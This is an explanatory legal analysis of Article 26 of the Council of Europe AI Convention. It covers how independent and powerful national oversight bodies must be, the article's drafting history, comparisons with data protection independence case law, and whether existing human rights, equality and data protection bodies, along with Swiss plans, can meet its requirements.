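# Independent oversight bodies under Article 26 of the Council of Europe AI Convention

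## What does Article 26 require, and whom does it bind?

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. On 17 May 2024, its member states' foreign ministers met in Strasbourg and adopted a treaty on artificial intelligence, which the news agency Agence Europe described as the first international legal instrument meant to regulate AI.

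The Council of Europe (2024) opened this treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, as No. 225 in its Treaty Series. Governments negotiated it in the organisation's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, where the EU and eleven non-European states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part.

The Convention is a framework convention, so it sets out general principles and leaves the choice of means largely to the states that join. It covers AI systems from design to retirement, wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), helps with reading the text but is not an authoritative interpretation. The report stresses that the Convention creates no new human rights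 and instead obliges states to apply existing ones to AI. A state, or the EU, is a Party once the Convention legally binds it, which signature alone does not do.

Article 26 is the provision on domestic institutions. Under it, each Party must have at least one body of its own that checks compliance.

### The four paragraphs

The core duty is in paragraph 1, which requires each Party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to check whether the Convention's obligations are being met. A Party can therefore create a new body or give the job to an existing one, and it can divide the job among several. The treaty does not define "mechanism". According to the Explanatory Report, Parties need to review their existing supervisory bodies, and may then expand or redefine those bodies' functions or set up new bodies. The drafters expressly left that decision to the Parties.

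Paragraph 2 sets conditions on that discretion. The mechanisms must work "independently and impartially", by which the drafters meant functional independence, with enough distance from the relevant executive and legislative actors to do the job effectively. They must also have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". The text sets no minimum list of powers and does not mention inspections, access to source code, binding orders or fines. The French text, which is equally authentic, is no more specific. The certified bilingual copy from the Council of Europe (2024) uses "compétences" for "powers", a word that in French legal usage refers to an authority's remit as much as to its tools.

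Under Article 26(2), a mechanism oversees compliance with the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". In their commentary on another article, the drafters add "in their domestic legal system" to this phrase. A mechanism therefore works mostly from national standards, meaning the statutes, regulations or administrative measures through which the Party has carried out the treaty. It will have much more to enforce in a country with a detailed AI law than in one that has relied on circulars and guidance, and Article 26 does not clearly entitle it to find that the government implemented the treaty badly. However, paragraph 1 lacks the qualifying phrase, and Article 22 leaves every Party free to grant wider protection than the Convention requires, so a Party could give its mechanism the power to make such findings.

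Paragraph 3 requires a Party with more than one mechanism to take measures to help them co-operate effectively. Paragraph 4 requires a Party whose mechanisms are "different from existing human rights structures" to promote co-operation between the mechanisms and those structures. Both duties apply only "where practicable". The Explanatory Report gives examples of specialised human rights bodies: data protection authorities, which enforce the law on personal data; equality bodies, which assist victims of discrimination; and national human rights institutions, which states set up by constitution or law to protect and promote human rights generally. If a country gave the Article 26 task to its telecoms regulator, it would have to promote co-operation between the regulator and these bodies. Neither paragraph gives a human rights body a right to see a file or to give its view before the regulator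 decides.

This wording was almost final by the spring of 2024. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which went to the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly that March, has "In case" where the final text has "If", but is otherwise nearly identical.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 are firm by the Convention's standards. Many of its other articles oblige a Party only to "adopt or maintain measures", and some of those measures need only "seek to ensure" a result. A Party also cannot ratify the treaty and leave Article 26 out. Article 34 allows only one reservation (a formal opt-out from part of a treaty), which is for federal states whose central government cannot impose the obligations on their constituent states. However, Article 26 sets no separate deadline for setting up a mechanism, and Parties do not have to notify the Council of Europe which body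 they have chosen.

### How it differs from Article 8 and from human review

Article 8 also uses the word "oversight", but in a looser sense. It obliges Parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" for AI activities, suited to the context and the risk. The Explanatory Report lists a very wide range of measures that may count, including ethical guidelines, codes of practice, audits, certification, bias-detection tools, technical standards and education programmes. The drafters also encourage human oversight of systems. They distinguish oversight in Article 8, which is a general principle, from Article 26, which contains a "specific substantive obligation". The two articles are easy to confuse because the Article 8 list also includes data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions.

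Article 26 mechanisms have "duties" and "tasks" that they must carry out impartially, which only an institution or an office-holder can do. Bias tests and audit standards may help a Party satisfy Article 8, but no combination of them is an Article 26 mechanism.

Human review of individual decisions falls under Articles 14 and 15, which cover remedies and procedural safeguards. Under Article 14, people affected by a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed must have enough information to contest it and an effective possibility of complaining to "competent authorities". Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where a system significantly affects human rights. Amoroso (2026), in *Human Oversight as a Procedural Safeguard*, discusses human oversight under the Convention as a procedural protection.

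Suppose a city uses an AI system to select welfare claims for investigation. To meet Article 8, national rules might require the city to record the system's outputs and train staff to overrule it. Articles 14 and 15 protect a claimant who wants to challenge a decision to stop their payments. The Article 26 mechanism has a wider scope, checking whether this city and every other public body with such a system follow the rules that implement the Convention.

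Article 26 does not oblige the mechanism to hear complaints. A Party may send them to a different authority, though there is good reason to combine the two jobs, since complaints help an overseer decide where to look. Article 14 requires that documentation about systems with a potentially significant effect on human rights be provided to "bodies authorised to access that information". The treaty does not specify that the Article 26 mechanism is one of those bodies, but a Party that left it out would have some trouble explaining how the mechanism had the "necessary powers".

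### Public authorities, companies and exemptions

Article 3 sets the Convention's scope and so determines what the mechanism must oversee. Each Party must apply the Convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a border-control or benefits system under a government contract. The drafters read "public authority" broadly, as any public-law entity from the municipal to the supranational level, plus private persons when they exercise official authority.

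Parties have a weaker obligation regarding all other private actors. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from these actors' AI activities, but it can choose between two options. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the Convention's principles and its rules on remedies, risk management and implementation, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. According to the Explanatory Report, the second option need not involve new legislation, and administrative or even voluntary measures can be enough. However, the drafters expected Parties that choose this option to develop their approach over time.

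Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's database, listed three declarations on 23 October 2026. Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The EU undertook to apply Chapters II to VI through its own AI Act. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, had made no declaration and can wait until they ratify to make one.

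Norway and the EU have promised to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but Article 26 is in Chapter VII. One could conclude that oversight of companies is optional. A Party might bind companies to every principle in Chapters II to VI and still limit its oversight mechanism to the public sector.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the text. The academic article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reads the treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. Article 26 refers to "the obligations in this Convention" with no exception for any chapter, and the duty to address private-sector risks is one of those obligations. The gap in the chapter numbers can also be explained by the content of Chapter VII, which concerns governments meeting, reporting, co-operating and setting up institutions.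 A Party could not "apply" most of that to a company's activities. The better reading is that the mechanism must cover the private sector whichever option the Party has chosen. However, neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report expressly settles the point, so a government could still argue for a smaller mandate.

Even on the better reading, the choice between the two options changes what a mechanism can oversee, because Article 26 requires an oversight mechanism but does not supply the rules it enforces. If Norway ratifies on its present terms, its mechanism could check companies against national rules on, for example, discrimination and risk management. A Ukrainian mechanism would have to begin with whatever measures Ukraine had selected. If one of these were a voluntary code, the mechanism could report that a company had ignored it, but the company would not have broken any law that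 the mechanism could act on.

Some activities fall outside the mandatory scope altogether:

- **National security.** A Party need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although they must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Regular police work stays inside, as long as national security is not at stake. So does a dual-use system when its intended use has nothing to do with national security.
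- **National defence.** The Convention does not cover it at all.
- **Research and development.** Systems not yet available for use are outside, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The national security exemption matters most for Article 26. A Party could keep an intelligence service's AI systems entirely outside its mechanism's oversight without breaching the article, and the treaty gives the mechanism no procedure for disputing a claim that the exemption applies.

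### Who checks the Parties

At the international level, oversight falls to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of the Parties' own representatives. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers (the organisation's decision-making body) or a majority of the Parties asks. The Conference can identify problems with implementation, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the Convention. Its recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expected Parties to take them into account in good faith. If two Parties disagree about the treaty, Article 29 directs them to negotiation or other peaceful means, and the Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement.

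The Convention does not create a committee of independent experts to visit countries or grade their performance, or a procedure for individuals to complain to the Conference. The closest provision allows the Conference to propose to the Committee of Ministers "appropriate ways to engage relevant expertise".

Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done to give effect to the two scope provisions of Article 3, on public authorities and on private actors. Article 24 does not mention Article 26. Reports arguably have to cover the oversight mechanism anyway, because the first scope provision obliges a Party to apply "this Convention" to its public authorities, and Article 26 is part of the Convention. But if a government described its AI legislation in detail and included only a line about who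 supervises it, Article 24 would give little ground for objection. Much will depend on the reporting format, which the Conference has yet to decide. A compulsory question on each mechanism's budget, powers and appointment rules would largely solve this problem.

### Legal status in December 2026

Article 26 does not yet bind anyone. The Convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026, the Overheid.nl register listed 21 signatories and one ratification. That ratification was by the EU, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced it on 15 May 2026.

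The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed for the treaty to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. The EU's own member states are unlikely to contribute to the three. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), EU governments took the position that the EU has exclusive competence here and that only the EU should become a Party. The only exception is that the European Commission should propose that the member states join as well if the EU fails to obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. The Conference adopts its rules of procedure in the year after entry into force, so this proposal would probably come too late to help bring the treaty into force.

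The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The one other ratification needed could come from the same group or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay.

The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, the day after the register's date, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, and the first national reports would not have been due until early 2029.

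## How independent and how powerful must an oversight body be?

Article 26 requires an oversight mechanism to work independently and impartially and to have the "necessary" powers, but it defines none of these terms. Paragraphs 141 to 143 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report come closest to a definition, and they are fairly lenient. A Party may place its mechanism inside a government body if the mechanism is separate enough from the officials it oversees to do its job. The negotiators did not adopt the stricter standard in European data protection law, which requires complete independence.

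### Paragraphs 141 to 143 of the Explanatory Report

Paragraph 141 leaves the form of the mechanism to each Party, on the understanding that it will have "sufficient powers" to carry out its oversight effectively. Whether its powers are sufficient therefore depends on whether the oversight works. A body that cannot find out which AI systems the police use cannot oversee them, so the mechanism needs at least some power to obtain information. A power to impose fines or issue binding orders is harder to derive from this standard, because some ombudsman institutions achieve a good deal through public reports and recommendations.

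Paragraph 142 sets the standard of functional independence, which is a sufficient distance from "relevant actors within both executive and legislative branches, subject to oversight". The punctuation is unclear, but "subject to oversight" most naturally describes the actors, so the mechanism needs distance from the people whose AI systems it checks. On this reading, a mechanism that oversees the police must be at a distance from the interior ministry but could perhaps sit in the justice ministry.

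The drafters add that different legal systems can achieve functional independence in different ways. Their one example is an oversight function inside a government body whose job is to "assess or supervise" AI. The example is narrow, since it does not mention government bodies that promote or buy AI.

Paragraph 143 treats powers, expertise and resources as safeguards for independence. A mechanism that has to borrow engineers from the ministry it is inspecting will depend on that ministry for its findings. The expertise must cover human rights as well as technology. However, none of the three paragraphs covers who appoints or dismisses the head of the mechanism, who sets its budget, or whether a minister may give it instructions.

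The commentary is not authoritative, so its weight is open to argument. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows interpreters to use preparatory material to confirm the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words or to resolve an ambiguity. The word "independently" is vague enough that the commentary will probably have a lot of influence on how it is interpreted.

Governments also had time to object to the sentence about embedded oversight. It was already in the draft commentary attached to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which the organisation sent to its Parliamentary Assembly on 26 March 2024, about seven weeks before ministers adopted the treaty. The commentary would not prevent a national court from deciding that a unit under a minister's control does not act "independently" in any ordinary sense.

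### How the clause changed during the negotiations

The chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed the first text in June 2022. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) would have required Parties to have "national supervisory authorities" to check compliance, in particular with the rules on risk and impact assessment. The same article required procedures for imposing a moratorium or ban on an AI system.

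The chair's next version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), dates from 6 January 2023. It kept the supervisory authorities, in Article 29, but moved the power to impose moratoria and bans to the article on risk management. Both versions required the authorities to be "independent and impartial in the exercise of their duties".

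By July 2023 the draft text referred to "effective mechanisms" instead of authorities. Article 25 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) gave these mechanisms the task to "oversee and supervise" compliance with all of the Convention's obligations. It also required Parties to give them the necessary powers and expertise, which the January text had not. The next draft, which the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, moved the provision to Article 26 and shortened "oversee and supervise" to "oversee".

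The evidence that these changes steadily weakened the provision is mixed. "Mechanism" is a looser word than "authority", and "supervise" can imply a power to direct that "oversee" does not. But between January and July, the remit widened from risk assessment to the whole Convention. The independence requirement hardly changed. All four drafts linked independence to how the body exercises its duties, and none prohibited instructions from ministers or used the word "complete". The negotiators therefore did not start with the data protection standard and weaken it.

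The removal of "supervise" is especially weak evidence of what governments wanted. An asterisk marked the July article as a proposal from the chair that the Committee had not yet discussed, so governments had not agreed to the word in the first place. They may have rejected a stronger form of control, or they may have thought the article did not need two verbs.

The July article on remedies gave people no right to complain to an authority. The Council of Europe's December draft added one in Article 14(c), in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed. It would have given people "an effective possibility" of complaining to "the oversight mechanism referred to in Article 26". A softer option, in a second pair of brackets, would have let people complain to public authorities, including the mechanism "where appropriate". By March 2024 the brackets and the reference to Article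 26 were gone, and the final Article 14 refers only to "competent authorities".

The negotiators had the option of linking complaints directly to the oversight mechanism, but they adopted a treaty without that link. This is good evidence that a Party does not have to let people complain to its mechanism. A Party can still name the mechanism as one of the competent authorities that receive complaints, so the omission does not show that governments wanted to keep complaints away from it. The right to complain was also in doubt in December, but the negotiators kept it in the treaty.

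The drafts do not record which governments asked for the change, or why. A country whose courts or ombudsman already handled such complaints would have had an innocent reason to prefer the broader phrase. Every provision in the December text was also subject to "preliminary scrutiny reservations", meaning that governments had not yet finally accepted any of it.

### What the human rights and equality networks asked for

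Some of the bodies that might do this work had asked for much more detail. In April 2023, ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, sent the Committee their views on the draft chapter on follow-up and oversight. They wrote on behalf of more than 60 public bodies in over 40 European states.

The *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* asked for both formal and functional independence. Formal independence generally means that the law separates a body from the government, for example through its own founding statute and protected appointments. The two networks wanted the commentary to spell out such safeguards, using Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, as one of its models. They called powers to investigate, handle complaints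 and make decisions a "prerequisite" for ensuring compliance.

| Request | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Independent and impartial work | Included in Article 26(2) |
| Formal as well as functional independence | Not included; the commentary describes only functional independence |
| Adequate resources | Included in Article 26(2) |
| All powers necessary for the task | Included in general terms in Article 26(2) |
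| Investigation and intervention | Not named |
| Handling of individual complaints | Partly included; Article 14 refers to "competent authorities" |
| Decisions and, where appropriate, administrative sanctions | Not named |
| Access to all necessary information, including source code | Not named; Article 14 provides documentation to "authorised" bodies |
| Co-operation with human rights bodies, including duties to inform and consult them | Partly included; co-operation only "where practicable", with no duty to inform or consult |

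Independence and resources are marked "included" in the table, but they were already in the 2022 draft, so their inclusion cannot be credited to the networks. The networks also asked for oversight bodies to have "all powers necessary for the effective fulfillment of their tasks", and very similar wording appeared in the July draft three months later. The timing is consistent with influence, but the chair could also have taken the phrase from another source.

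The power to investigate is probably the most important of those left out of the final text. Without it, an oversight mechanism has to rely on what agencies and companies choose to disclose. Arguably, "necessary powers" already includes it, since oversight would hardly be effective otherwise. The argument is weaker for access to source code, because an overseer can often detect discrimination by testing a system's outputs. It would still need the code, or something close to it, to investigate some kinds of fault.

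### Complete independence in data protection law

The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* sets more detailed requirements for data protection authorities than Article 26 of the AI Convention sets for oversight bodies. Article 15 requires the authorities to act with "complete independence and impartiality" and forbids them to seek or accept instructions. They have powers to investigate, intervene, issue decisions on violations, and go to court or refer cases there, and they may impose administrative sanctions. They must deal with complaints and publish regular reports, and governments must consult them on proposed laws and administrative measures that involve processing personal data. Parties must also tell the Council of Europe which authorities they have designated, a step Article 26 does not require.

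EU law uses the same phrase, "complete independence", which the EU's highest court has explained in two cases about the 1995 data protection directive. The General Data Protection Regulation has since replaced the directive and keeps the requirement.

The first case, *Commission v Germany* (2010), concerned the German authorities that monitored how companies handled personal data. In every German state, these authorities were subject to scrutiny by the state government. Germany argued that the directive required only functional independence, meaning independence from the companies under supervision, and that government scrutiny was just the administration checking its own work. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument and held that an authority must be free from any direct or indirect outside influence, including the government's.

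The judges accepted that the scrutiny was meant only to ensure that the authorities followed the law. But they noted that a government can have an interest in weak enforcement even when a private company holds the data. The government may be the company's partner in a project, want access to its database for tax or police purposes, or want to protect an important local employer. The "mere risk" of political influence was therefore enough to breach the directive. One danger was "prior compliance", where an authority adjusts its decisions to what its superiors are likely to want. The authorities also had to remain above any suspicion of partiality.

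Austria's data protection commission had stronger legal protection, since its members were independent by statute and nobody could give them instructions in their work. It still failed. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), found that functional independence of this kind was essential but "not by itself sufficient". It identified three problems:

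- The member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official, whose superior supervised that official's work and could influence promotion.
- The commission's staff were officials of the Federal Chancellery, which the commission itself had to supervise.
- The Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about every aspect of the commission's work.

Austria did not have to give the commission a separate budget. The Court allowed a data protection authority to come under a ministry's budget, as long as the way it was funded and staffed did not compromise its independence.

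Under Article 26, by contrast, the Austrian commission would probably pass the Explanatory Report's test of a "sufficient degree of distance", because its members took no instructions. Germany's losing argument, that independence mainly means distance from those under supervision, is also close to the most natural reading of paragraph 142.

The German ruling gives some support to a stricter reading of Article 26. Before considering the word "complete", the judges said that independence, for a public body, normally means freedom from instructions and pressure. If that is the ordinary meaning, "independently" in Article 26 arguably carries some of it too. However, the Court was interpreting EU law, and its full standard depended on "complete", which Article 26 lacks. The commentary also supports a less strict reading. The argument for a stricter reading is strongest against direct instructions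 from a minister, and weaker against shared staff or a reporting duty.

### The case for a flexible standard

There are reasonable arguments against copying the data protection model. AI is used across almost all of government and the economy, so several existing regulators may share oversight, and some of them will be part of ministries. The Explanatory Report cites the Parties' diverse legal systems and the very wide range of AI uses as reasons to give governments flexibility in carrying out the Convention.

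The drafters were also writing for countries outside Europe, whose administrative traditions differ widely. In the United States, for instance, the president can dismiss the heads of government departments at will. A treaty that barred bodies led by such officials from the oversight role would have excluded much of the American federal government.

Before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Germany argued on democratic grounds that officials who can intervene in the affairs of citizens and companies should answer to a minister, who in turn answers to parliament. The same argument applies to AI oversight bodies. The Court replied that democracy does not require this chain of command, because parliament or the government can appoint an authority's management, parliament can define its powers and require reports, and courts can review its decisions. This reply is convincing for a specialist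 regulator, but it does not settle whether every country should have to organise AI oversight in the same way.

The commentary could have included basic protections and still been flexible about form. A rule against ministerial instructions in individual cases, for example, could apply to a ministry unit as easily as to a separate agency. Convention 108+ contains such a rule and is open to states outside Europe, but it is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026), on 15 May 2026 it had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needed. That delay is only weak evidence that strict independence deters governments from ratifying, because the AI Convention needs just five ratifications and does not have them either.

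### A ministry unit under both standards

Suppose a country designates an AI unit in its digital ministry as its Article 26 mechanism. The ministry also funds AI companies and encourages other departments to use their products. A statute forbids the minister to interfere in the unit's investigations, but the minister can dismiss its head at any time.

The unit fails the complete independence standard. Its statutory protection is not enough, because Austria's commission had similar protection and still failed. The unit's staff work for a ministry whose AI projects they must check, and the ministry has an interest in the success of the companies it funds. The minister's power of dismissal creates an obvious risk of prior compliance, and nobody would need to prove that the minister had used it or threatened to. The Court has also ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's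 term early. The European Commission's press release on that ruling, *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities*, restates the principle that a mere risk of political influence is enough to breach the standard.

Under functional independence, the unit can qualify even though it sits inside a ministry, depending on whom it oversees. If its remit includes the digital ministry's own AI systems, the minister is one of the "relevant actors" from whom it needs distance. A head whom the minister can dismiss at will seems unlikely to have enough, so the unit should fail on this point. If another body oversees the digital ministry and the unit checks only hospitals and local councils, the government has a better case, and could point to years of decisions in which the minister had not intervened. That record would be useful evidence under Article 26 but would make little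 difference under the stricter standard.

The ministry's promotional work raises a separate problem, because Article 26 requires impartiality as well as independence. A unit whose minister has publicly promised to put AI in every hospital may be reluctant to report that a hospital's AI system discriminates against some patients. The commentary's example of embedded oversight does not clearly help the government here, because it refers to bodies that assess or supervise AI.

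The government could probably bring the unit within Article 26 without moving it out of the ministry. It could give the head a fixed term, allow dismissal only for serious misconduct, give the unit its own budget and technical staff, and have another body oversee the ministry's own AI projects and the companies it funds. The unit would still not be fully independent if its staff remained ministry officials whose superiors assessed their work and decided their promotions.

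## Can existing human rights, equality and data protection bodies do the work?

Existing bodies can do much of the work, but few could do all of it under their present mandates. Data protection authorities have strong powers, but only over personal data. Many national human rights institutions have a mandate almost as broad as the Convention's but can only make recommendations. Equality bodies specialise in discrimination, one of the main risks of AI systems, and their powers vary a lot between countries. A Party that relies on these bodies will probably have to combine several of them or extend one body's remit.

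### One body, several or a new one

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes "a real possibility" that multiple authorities will oversee AI across different sectors, especially where a country already has data protection authorities, equality bodies or national human rights institutions (paragraph 144).

The commentary on Article 1 also supports using existing bodies. A Party may implement the Convention through laws that apply to every technology, such as data protection and non-discrimination law, even if those laws predate the treaty. The authorities that already enforce them are then the obvious choice for oversight.

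It is less clear whether a government can leave its regulators as they are. Paragraph 141 of the commentary describes Article 26 as a duty to "adopt or maintain" effective mechanisms, and elsewhere the drafters explain that this phrase allows Parties to rely on what they already have. But the article requires a Party to "establish or designate" a mechanism, and designating a body means giving it a task. A data protection authority that nobody has asked to oversee the Convention has no duty to examine an AI system that processes no personal data. Only the treaty text is binding, so a formal designation seems to be the minimum.

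If a government designates one existing body, the public knows where to go, but parliament will usually have to widen that body's mandate. If it designates several, each can stay in its own field, but some AI systems may not be covered by any of them. If it creates a new authority, parliament can write the mandate to match the Convention, but the authority will need time to recruit staff and its work will still overlap with that of the data protection authority.

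Many countries have already combined the human rights and equality functions in one body. When ENNHRI and Equinet wrote to the negotiators in 2023, ENNHRI had over 40 members and Equinet had 47, but together they represented "over 60" bodies, so a good number must have belonged to both networks.

### What each kind of body can reach

The table compares the three kinds of body under the main European and international standards: the General Data Protection Regulation for data protection authorities, two EU directives from 2024 for equality bodies, and the Paris Principles for national human rights institutions. The Paris Principles are minimum standards that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993. National law may give a body more than these standards require, and outside the EU it may give an equality body or data protection authority less.

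| | Data protection authority | Equality body | National human rights institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Processing of personal data | Discrimination, on the grounds and in the fields that the law covers | Human rights in general |
| Independence | Complete independence | No instructions from government or anyone else | Founding law, secure terms of office and funding free of government control |
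| Investigation | Can demand information and gain access to premises | Can open an inquiry if it suspects discrimination | Can hear people and obtain documents |
| Individual complaints | Must handle them | Receives complaints and assists victims | Optional |
| Binding orders and fines | Both, though a state may exempt public bodies from fines | Binding decisions only where national law provides for them | Usually neither |
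| Technical staff | Law requires adequate human and technical resources | Law requires adequate human and technical resources | Adequate funding, with no specific technical requirement |
| Parts of the Convention within reach | Article 11 (privacy), and parts of Articles 8 and 14 to 16 where a system processes personal data | Articles 10 and 17 (equality and non-discrimination) and part of Article 18 (disability) | All the human rights provisions and much of Article 5 (democracy and the rule of law), mostly through reports and advice |

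Data protection authorities look like the strongest candidates, because most AI systems that make decisions about people process personal data. However, their powers are weaker over public authorities, the part of the Convention's scope that no Party can avoid. EU law allows member states to exempt public bodies from data protection fines, and it bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. If judges began to rely on an AI system to assess the strength of evidence, the data protection authority would have little power to address a serious rule-of-law problem.

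Other systems use no personal data. Suppose a police force uses AI to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol, based only on the number of crimes recorded in each district. If past policing concentrated on minority areas, the system may keep sending officers there. The data protection authority may have no jurisdiction, because the system holds no information about identifiable people. The equality body could investigate if national discrimination law covers policing, but in some countries it does not. A national human rights institution could study the system and publish its findings, but the police could usually ignore its recommendations.

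Human rights, equality and data protection bodies are not obvious choices to oversee Article 12, on the reliability of AI systems. A hospital system that makes random errors for every group of patients may not discriminate, and it may use personal data mostly lawfully. A medical regulator would be better placed to examine it. The overseers in paragraph 144 therefore need help from sectoral regulators even in a country where all three bodies exist and work well.

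Some signatories do not have all three kinds of body. Neither the United States nor Japan has a national human rights institution, and the United States also has no general data protection authority.

### The EU directives on equality bodies

Equality bodies show how legislation can strengthen an existing institution's powers. Older EU law required member states to have bodies that could independently help victims, carry out surveys and publish reports. It did not guarantee them investigative powers or an adequate budget, and some countries gave them very little of either.

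In May 2024 the EU adopted two directives on equality bodies, with almost identical rules. Directive 2024/1499 covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin; discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation; and sex discrimination in social security and in access to goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination in employment. Under both, equality bodies must be free from instructions and have the resources they need. They must also be able to open inquiries, obtain information, give opinions or decisions on cases, and take part in court proceedings.

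The preamble to Directive 2024/1499 mentions AI and recommends giving equality bodies enough human and technical resources to assess whether automated systems comply with non-discrimination rules. This is close to Article 26's requirement of "necessary powers, expertise and resources", though a preamble does not create a binding duty. The directives also leave a gap by letting each member state choose between binding decisions and non-binding opinions. An equality body that can only give opinions has to persuade a court before it can stop a discriminatory system.

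Member states had until 19 June 2026 to transpose the directives into national law. Transposition gives equality bodies legal powers, but their ability to examine AI systems will depend on their budgets and recruitment in the following years.

The directives may also matter for Article 26 outside the EU. Seven signatories are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Candidates must align their laws with EU law before they join, so they have a reason to give their equality bodies these powers whatever they decide about the Convention.

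### Staff and expertise

A body can make little use of its legal powers without the staff to exercise them. ENNHRI and Equinet reported in 2023 that their members were already handling complaints about AI, advising companies that develop it, and working with governments to map its use by public authorities. This is good evidence that these bodies can do the work. But the two networks were arguing that their own members should have a role, and they did not say how many members did such work or how many technical staff those members had.

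Austria illustrates the pressure on data protection authorities. The *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Austria's Datenschutzbehörde, covers data protection, freedom of information, AI, political advertising and platform work. *Data Protection Supervision 2025*, a summary by the law firm eh.at, describes supervision in Austria as broader, more complex and more resource-intensive than before. Austria's experience shows that AI oversight may arrive together with several other new tasks that draw on the same staff, although it cannot show how well other authorities would cope.

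These authorities may also lack the right expertise. The Datenschutzbehörde itself described market surveillance, which means checking products on the market, as completely different from protecting fundamental rights. Germany's government had a similar concern when it drafted its law to implement the EU AI Act. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute, the government did not choose the federal data protection commissioner to supervise high-risk AI systems in the draft, partly because data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation.

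In an expert statement to the German parliament, Sombetzki (2026) argued for involving the data protection authorities and emphasised that oversight must be independent and expert when the state itself uses high-risk AI. This argument is stronger under Article 26 than under product-safety law, because the Convention is mainly about human rights and focuses first on public authorities. A product regulator would need some retraining in human rights, and a data protection authority would need some in product testing.

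### What signatories outside the EU plan to do

Switzerland signed the Convention on 27 March 2025. The Federal Office of Justice had already compared federal law with each article of the treaty in its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). Existing law seemed sufficient for some articles, but Swiss law had no provisions corresponding to Article 26. The office concluded that parliament would have to legislate, either to assign oversight to one or more existing authorities or to create a new one.

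The office also believes that oversight should extend to the private sector where fundamental rights have a direct or indirect effect between private parties. This supports the reading that an Article 26 mechanism must cover companies, though only within the limits that Swiss law sets on those rights.

The office went further in a factsheet for a workshop in October 2025, the *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*. It gave these examples of authorities that already deal with part of the subject:

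- the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, for personal data
- the financial market regulator FINMA, for the way banks and insurers manage AI risks
- the Federal Office of Communications, for some questions about telecoms and media
- cantonal authorities, for matters under cantonal law
- the courts, when a dispute involves AI

According to the factsheet, no Swiss authority covers the whole Convention, and some do not meet its independence requirements. The factsheet does not list which ones fall short, but the Federal Office of Communications is a likely example because it belongs to a government department. The data protection commissioner has a much stronger claim to independence because parliament elects them. The commissioner can issue binding orders but cannot impose fines.

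The *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention* also shows how gaps in the underlying law would limit any overseer. Swiss data protection law gives people a right to state their views on fully automated decisions, but not when an AI score only informs a human decision. Swiss law has no general ban on discrimination between private parties. The federal administration has a list of its AI projects, but its offices report to the list voluntarily, so even an overseer with excellent engineers would struggle to inspect systems it didn't know about.

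Switzerland has not decided which body will carry out the oversight. In the factsheet, the office said that a new federal AI authority was conceivable but that there was no political decision yet. It thought the alternative, widening an existing authority's mandate, risked fragmenting responsibilities. The government had planned to prepare draft legislation for consultation by the end of 2026. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that the government took note of the progress on 28 October 2026. The consultation is now due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), and parliament will debate the legislation only after that.

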